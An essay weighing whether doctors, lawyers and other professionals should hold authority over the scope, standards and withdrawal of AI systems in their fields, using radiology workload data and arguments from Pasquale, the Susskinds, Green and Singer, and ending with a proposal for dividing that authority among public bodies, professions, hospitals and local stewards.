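How easily errors can be detected matters as much as how often they occur. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators usually recover recordings of what the crew and the aircraft did. A court can establish within minutes that a citation is false. But an auditor who wrongly relies on an AI system that found no problem may never learn of the mistake unless the company fails, and a patient with a missed tumour may go to a different hospital when symptoms appear. When errors are hard to detect, a rule enforced only after complaints will punish a few unlucky people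 and miss most of the mistakes. In audit, the FRC addresses this by inspecting a sample of files every year, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. Medicine and law rarely do this for decisions made with AI.

Employers also differ in how well they can monitor an AI system. A bank or an airline has specialist staff, and its regulator can require it to monitor the system and hold a manager responsible for doing so. A lawyer practising alone is the user, the supervisor and the deployer. She can follow California's instruction to reassess her software after an update by reading about the change and repeating a few old tasks. But she writes perhaps 20 briefs a year, too few to measure whether the software's error rate has doubled, so somebody else would have to test it for her.

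A strong employer can also overrule the professional, and the older rules guard against this in ways that have little to do with technology. An airline can't lawfully order a captain to take off in an aircraft she considers unsafe. A construction company can't apply an engineer's seal for her. California's junior lawyers have a duty to refuse, which they can cite when a partner insists. Dr A has a duty to raise concerns about the reading order, but no rule in her professional code lets her change it. If she stopped reading X-rays in protest, her patients would wait longer for a diagnosis.

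## Arguments for and against governance by professionals

Dr A can object to the order in which her department reads X-rays, but she can't change it. Some writers think members of her profession should be able to. They argue that members of a profession, individually or through their professional bodies, should have authority over AI in their field as well as a duty to use it well. This authority would cover which tasks and cases the AI handles (*scope*), how well it must perform and how people must work with it (*standards*), and taking it out of use (*withdrawal*).

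Professionals' authority over these systems could be a right to be consulted, a veto or the final decision. Few people object to consultation, so the dispute is mostly about vetoes and final decisions. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for operating room managers, reports a call for surgeons to be "the final arbiter" of AI-assisted technology in surgical care. Robohub's *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* is more specific, arguing that doctors should be able to inspect the data that go into their software, restrict where people use it, and demand outputs that don't put some groups at a disadvantage.

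### Two defences of the claim

*The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's 2020 book, proposes four rules for the people who build AI. Their systems should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not pass themselves off as human, should not intensify arms races, and should always identify who made, controls and owns them. Pasquale bases the first rule on the value of meaningful work to the people who do it and to the communities they help run.

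A rule that AI should complement professionals doesn't give them authority over it. Dr A's software complements her work, but she has no say in how her department uses it. Pasquale argued for that authority in an interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine *Commonweal*, saying that professions at their best "distribute power over a sector to labor", so that investors and politicians don't hold all of it. Building a robot doctor takes enormous amounts of data and money, so a few technology firms would end up with disproportionate influence over medicine. Many more developers can build tools that assist doctors, and they are more likely to treat doctors as partners.

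This argument has become harder to apply since 2020, because an assistant may depend on a language model from one of a few large companies. It applies more easily to a system like CORA, the dermatology assistant, which ran on a model that a clinic can host itself.

A 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* makes a more practical case, which Singer (2026) summarises and then attacks in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University described a robot that autonomously clipped and divided the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the animals' bodies. American and European rules call for human oversight of such systems but don't define what that means in an operation, where decisions take seconds. The commentary warns that if surgeons don't help to write the definition, engineers, administrators and regulators will write it without them.

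Some rules need a practitioner's knowledge. For example, someone who has removed gallbladders can judge whether a surgeon has time to take over from an AI system between clipping and cutting. Surgeons have also started work on broader governance. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (Hassan, Coert and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 items under four themes, agreed through a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. Agreement among experts doesn't show that following the items makes patients safer, but hospitals can test whether it does.

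### Testing the premises

The case for professional authority can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Governing AI well in a field takes knowledge that people gain by working in it.
2. Professionals have a duty to the client, whereas makers and employers have other interests.
3. The public trusts AI more when professionals are in charge of it.
4. Professional bodies can already discipline members who neglect their duties.
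5. Therefore, professionals should hold authority over the scope, standards and withdrawal of AI in their field.

The premise about knowledge is well supported. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen says that the results of medical AI may vary widely between hospitals, depending on their resources, staffing and training and on who uses it. People who understand the technology can still misjudge the work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Humanizing Automation* replies that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. Ten years after Hinton's advice, the UK is short of 2,300 radiologists, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where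 it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

Richard and Daniel Susskind (2018) think that professionals overrate their tacit knowledge. In *The Future of the Professions*, they describe an "AI Fallacy", the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. The chess champion Garry Kasparov could not have explained his play well enough for a programmer to reproduce it, but IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 by considering up to 330 million moves a second.

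Doctors' inability to explain their feel for a diagnosis is therefore a poor reason to think that AI can't make it. But governing AI also requires knowing what the diagnosis is for and which mistakes matter. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove et al., 2026) draws on interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and 11 physicians at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". A radiologist knows which prostate scans deserve that answer and can ask for the software to be tested on them, but still needs someone to count its errors across many cases.

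The premise about duty to the client also has some support from Liège. Radiologists there felt pressure to adopt software they didn't think they needed, in case they "miss the boat", and one expected sellers to try to make doctors dependent on their products. A professional with a duty to the patient has grounds to resist, but her employer influences her salary, workload and career. The premise is a reason to protect professionals who ask for a system to be stopped, but it doesn't show that they will ask when stopping it would leave them worse off.

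Evidence on public trust mostly concerns who makes decisions about individual patients, rather than who governs the systems. Melissa Silverberg, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, reports a survey in which 67.3 percent of patients were comfortable with a radiologist and AI reading their images together. In Liège, one patient said "there has to be a physician behind it", while another compared AI to a plumber's tools and saw no need to be told about it. These patients want an identifiable doctor to make and explain the decision. They may not care whether doctors or managers choose the software's threshold, provided someone chooses it well.

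CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* emphasises the accountability that comes with a professional licence. A medical board can suspend a doctor but not a software company. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) suggests that regulators of AI advice should look first to the rules that already govern human professionals.

Those rules would need changes before they could cover stewardship. According to *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, American medical boards and state authorities defer to peer review inside institutions such as hospitals. Colleagues used to judging whether a doctor treated a patient competently would have to judge whether she left a failing system running too long. They would also be judging a coworker's handling of a system they may have used themselves.

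Together, the premises about knowledge and duty justify giving professionals a real share in decisions and probably the power to stop a system quickly. They don't establish that professionals should have the final say on everything, because patients also have knowledge and interests, and a duty to current clients doesn't settle what a profession owes to people who can't afford to become clients.

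### Guarding clients or guarding income

The Susskinds' criticism centers on people without access to a professional. They say society struck a "grand bargain" with the professions, giving them exclusive rights to provide certain services in return for looking after the relevant expertise. According to the ABA Journal, the bargain also brings professionals self-regulation, prestige and good incomes. The Susskinds think it no longer works because most people can't afford first-rate professionals, professionals' methods are antiquated and often opaque, and the best expertise reaches only a few people. Richard Susskind asks whether professionals are benevolent custodians of their knowledge or jealous guards, and the lawyers' website 2Civility says they are jealous guards.

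As one alternative, the Susskinds describe a nurse practitioner using a diagnostic system to do work that once needed a doctor. If doctors controlled the scope of medical AI, they could forbid this and say they were protecting patients. Singer, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that medicine has a history of such behaviour. Laws on who may provide which treatment have long limited competition from nurse practitioners, often with little evidence that this benefits patients.

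Pasquale is open about the economic side of his position, saying in LPE Project's *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation* that technology policy should make AI raise wages for most workers instead of replacing them. That is a respectable aim, but a patient who can't get an appointment may reasonably ask why she should bear the burden. The Susskinds themselves offer a better reply when they warn that technology companies could become the new gatekeepers and put up their own barriers, so taking authority away from doctors wouldn't necessarily give it to patients.

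The objection is stronger for some of the claim's three parts than for others. Professionals have an obvious stake in scope, because allowing AI to work alone can eliminate some of their jobs. They have less to gain from suspending a system that has started to miss tumours, especially if the suspension adds to their work. It therefore makes sense to trust them more with emergency withdrawal than with deciding whether AI may work without them.

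### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect (Green, 2021). He later noted a practical reason for this, which is that overseers have many cases to review and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Green (2021) also found that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift blame onto front-line staff.

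He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

This objection applies mainly to the tool adoption model, which relies on case-by-case checks. Stewards would have to produce much the same evidence that Green asks for, including how many errors reviewers catch. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a study of European rules for medical software, similarly separates "human oversight" of each output, such as confirming a suspected tumour, from oversight of the whole system, such as reviewing its logs to make sure it works.

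But stewards can also make a hospital's oversight look stronger than it is. A hospital could put three respected doctors on an AI committee, ignore their advice, and mention them in its publicity. One safeguard is for the hospital to publish what the committee has refused or suspended, and when managers have overruled it. If a committee has refused nothing in three years, someone should check whether that is because the hospital chose its systems well.

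### What a veto can cost

A profession that requires a human in every decision may do harm where AI alone performs better. Suppose a service makes 50,000 decisions a year, and 2 percent are wrong when the AI decides alone but 3 percent are wrong when professionals review its output. A rule requiring review would then cause 500 extra errors a year. Each would look like an ordinary human mistake, so nobody would connect it with the rule. But a single death after an unsupervised AI error would probably lead to an inquiry. The patients in Liège also found errors by physicians easier to accept than errors by AI. A professional body would therefore face much more pressure to keep the rule than to drop it.

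Requiring a human to review every case can be less expensive than it sounds. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* assumes that European guidelines and the EU AI Act currently require at least one human reader for each mammogram. Reading one takes between 30 and 60 seconds. At 45 seconds each, one reader would need 1,250 hours to read 100,000 mammograms, less than a radiologist's working year. In fields where a review takes an hour, the same rule could make a service unaffordable.

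None of this rules out a veto, but it affects how a veto should work. It could expire after a year unless the profession showed, by comparing error rates with and without human review, that the review was still worth its cost. The profession would have to publish those rates so that outsiders could see when it was keeping the veto to protect jobs.

Singer would instead let patients accept or decline AI-assisted care. Developers would have to disclose their systems' limitations, and independent groups could evaluate products without controlling access to them. Developers would be liable for defects, and clinicians for decisions they controlled. But liability works slowly when a missed tumour takes years to appear. Few patients could compare sepsis alert systems on the way to hospital, and even those with time to choose would depend on someone to measure the error rates and explain them.

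### Supervision on top of a full job

Most practitioners also lack the time, data and training to govern anything. Radiology has the best evidence on time, because it took up AI early. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that 75 percent of UK radiology departments used AI. In departments that used it to help interpret images, 15 percent of clinical directors said it had increased workloads, 13 percent said it had reduced them, and most saw no change. One radiologist said that AI slows down reports on stroke patients, because it means checking the AI's finding and often having to explain in the report that it is wrong.

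The year before the 2025 census, 37 percent of clinical directors reported more work because of AI and 56 percent reported no significant change, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The 2025 census had separate questions for each use of AI, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to find a trend. Both sets of figures are based on directors' impressions, not measured hours, and some of the tools were new.

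Smaller studies suggest where the time goes. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a 2026 study of NHS chest X-rays, most staff noticed little effect on their workload, but three radiologists who regularly read such X-rays said they had slowed down. One estimated reporting 1,400 a week instead of 1,500 because the software flagged so many findings that turned out not to matter. Radiologists in Liège told Koshmanova and colleagues that they examined scans exactly as before but now also had to interpret and supervise the software, with no reduction in their other work.

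Supervision doesn't always cancel the savings. In the college's parallel figures for oncology, 76 percent of cancer centres that use AI to plan radiotherapy say it reduces their workload, even though an oncologist checks every plan. The software outlines tumours and organs, and correcting an outline is much quicker than drawing one. But a radiologist who checks a mark on a scan still has to look at the rest of it. *Between automation and alienation* warns that AI will reduce burnout only if it lowers the total burden, instead of moving radiologists into a "supervision mode" of constant checking.

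Stewardship would take time on top of checking individual cases, and that time would have to come from the hours set aside for teaching, research and improving the service. UK radiologists typically had eight hours a week for such work in 2015 and have six now. The Royal College of Radiologists considers six hours the minimum for keeping up the evidence of competence that doctors need to stay licensed, which leaves no time for monitoring AI. In the same census, 92 percent of clinical directors said they lacked time for service improvements.

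Defenders of professional governance can fairly reply that someone has to do this work, whoever has the authority. Managers would also need time for it, and they would still have to ask radiologists which errors matter. The objection therefore counts against expecting every practitioner to do the work unpaid, but not against paying a few of them to do it.

### Standards for people outside the profession

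Some choices about AI affect people outside the profession. If a health service lets AI clear X-rays without a radiologist, the savings may pay for another clinic, while the extra errors may fall mostly on one group of patients. Radiologists can estimate both effects, but their training gives them no special right to decide whether the trade-off is fair. That is a reason for an elected or publicly accountable body to decide, much as Green proposes for government algorithms.

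The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The AI doctor is in. Do you trust it?* would leave most governance of these systems to the professions. Congress would set minimum rules, and doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would take an oath to validate AI before use, keep a human involved, educate people and correct mistakes. An oath could help conscientious people resist a hasty employer. But it gives patients no say in which errors are acceptable, and a professional who breaks it may face no penalty.

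Public bodies also have weaknesses. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI, and that putting all of it through the process for drugs or devices would often be too slow and expensive. Regulators can't see how each hospital uses a product. A public standard for missed tumours would be useful, but someone in Dr A's department would still have to notice that radiologists miss more tumours after seeing the all-clear.

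### Who could hold the role

Governance by professionals could be the job of some members of a profession rather than all of them. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, propose a new kind of doctor, the *clinical AI physician*. They point out that radiology, pathology and clinical genetics all began as technical aids to medicine and became specialties with their own training and standards. AI may need its own specialty too, particularly because it changes after a hospital has bought it.

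These physicians would learn to judge whether a model's test results apply to their own patients, watch for declining performance, manage updates, and explain risks to patients and colleagues. Mahajan and Bates answer sceptics who think all doctors could learn this by pointing out that not every doctor interprets biopsies. Choosing between three lung cancer models could be just as specialised if one works best with genetic data, another with scans and a third in certain groups of patients. Mahajan and Bates leave open whether the role should be a new specialty or a branch of an existing one, such as clinical informatics.

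The comparison with pathology is helpful but incomplete. A pathologist usually answers a question about one patient's tissue, whereas an AI physician would also be responsible for patterns across thousands of patients. She would need the power to change or stop the system to do this, but the proposal focuses on her expertise. Because her specialty is AI, she would also have a reason to keep it in use, just as radiologists may have a reason to keep it out of their work.

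| Possible holder | What the holder can see | What the holder can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every practitioner | Odd outputs, workarounds and what happens to individual patients | Her own decisions | Too few cases to measure an error rate |
| Clinical AI physician | Pooled results, the model's limits and the clinical setting | Advice to colleagues, and more if the employer grants it | Few such people exist, and their careers depend on AI |
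| Committee | Reports and results from several departments | Scope, thresholds and suspension, if it has the mandate | Can be slow, and members may each leave the work to others |
| Employer | Workload, contracts, costs and complaints | Purchases, staffing, budgets and suspension | Benefits from savings that may harm patients |
| Regulator | Faults across many organisations, if they report them | Access to the market and minimum standards | Far from the ward, and often slow |

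No one listed in the table can both see and change everything, so a great deal depends on how quickly a practitioner's report reaches someone who can act on it.

Staff who aren't doctors may be able to do part of the stewardship. *Reconfiguring work* (Aristidou, 2026) argues that when AI takes over one task in radiology, responsibilities shift across the whole department, including to radiographers, who take the images. Some radiologists may come to supervise a workflow. A radiographer might be better placed than a radiologist to notice that the software fails on images from one scanner, so reserving stewardship for doctors could exclude useful people.

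Cost also limits who can hold the role. People at large hospital systems have told Cohen that vetting one complex new algorithm, including how staff will use it, can cost $300,000 to $500,000. If ten hospitals shared a $400,000 evaluation, each would pay $40,000, plus the cost of testing whatever differs locally. The Biden administration wanted private "assurance labs" to do the shared evaluation under agreed standards. The Trump administration accepts there is a problem but has signalled that it dislikes this solution.

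### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how many errors reviewers catch, how many hours supervision takes, and whether a service does better with a human in every decision. Researchers could also compare hospitals where clinicians can suspend an AI system with hospitals where only managers can. Either result would do more to settle the dispute over professional authority than further analogies with pathology or nurse licensing. The answers will change as AI improves, so a profession that was right to insist on human review in one year may be wrong a few years later.

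Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose an AI system diagnosed as well as doctors at a tenth of the cost. Pasquale could still want doctors in charge, because he values meaningful work and wants power spread widely. The Susskinds would probably ask how many more people could now get a diagnosis. Singer would leave the choice to each patient. People who agree on the number of errors can also disagree about whether an AI's mistake is worse than a doctor's, or whether a small gain for most patients justifies a larger loss for a few.

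Supporters and critics of governance by professionals share some values. Susskind and Susskind ask whether we would be comfortable with AI passing life sentences or deciding to turn off life support, even if it could do these things well, and they call for public debate on such limits. So the view that some decisions belong to humans isn't held only by professionals defending their jobs.

### Dividing the authority

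Some of the questions are technical and others are about values, so it makes sense to give them to different people. Healthcare Management's *AI won't wait for regulators* proposes that national bodies set an enforceable baseline and a benchmark for clinical AI, and that hospitals have the authority to add their own arrangements. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a similar scheme for AI developers, in which a private organisation's experts evaluate models and a federal agency has final authority over the most consequential decisions. It warns that such divisions may not stay clear, as with US stock exchanges, which once had wide discretion to govern themselves while a federal regulator held powers in reserve.

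In a radiology service, a public body might decide which decisions need a human, how many missed cancers are tolerable, and how unevenly errors may fall on different groups. The profession would set standards for testing software and for reading with it. The hospital would pay for the monitoring and remain liable to patients. A named group of radiologists, radiographers and a statistician would control the local details and could suspend the software at once. Any radiologist could disregard the software's output in a particular case and report a fault.

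Dr A's colleagues could then change the reading order themselves, because that choice depends on knowledge of the work and puts little burden on other people. They could not decide alone whether the software should clear X-rays without their review. They would supply the error rates, but people whose jobs are not at stake, including patients, would make the decision.

The power to suspend also needs a limit, since radiologists could use it to keep out a system that threatens their work. A suspension might lapse after 30 days unless an outside reviewer agreed with the reasons for it. Some failing systems would return too early if the reviewer was careless or had too little data. Without a time limit, though, patients could unknowingly lose the benefit of a good system indefinitely.
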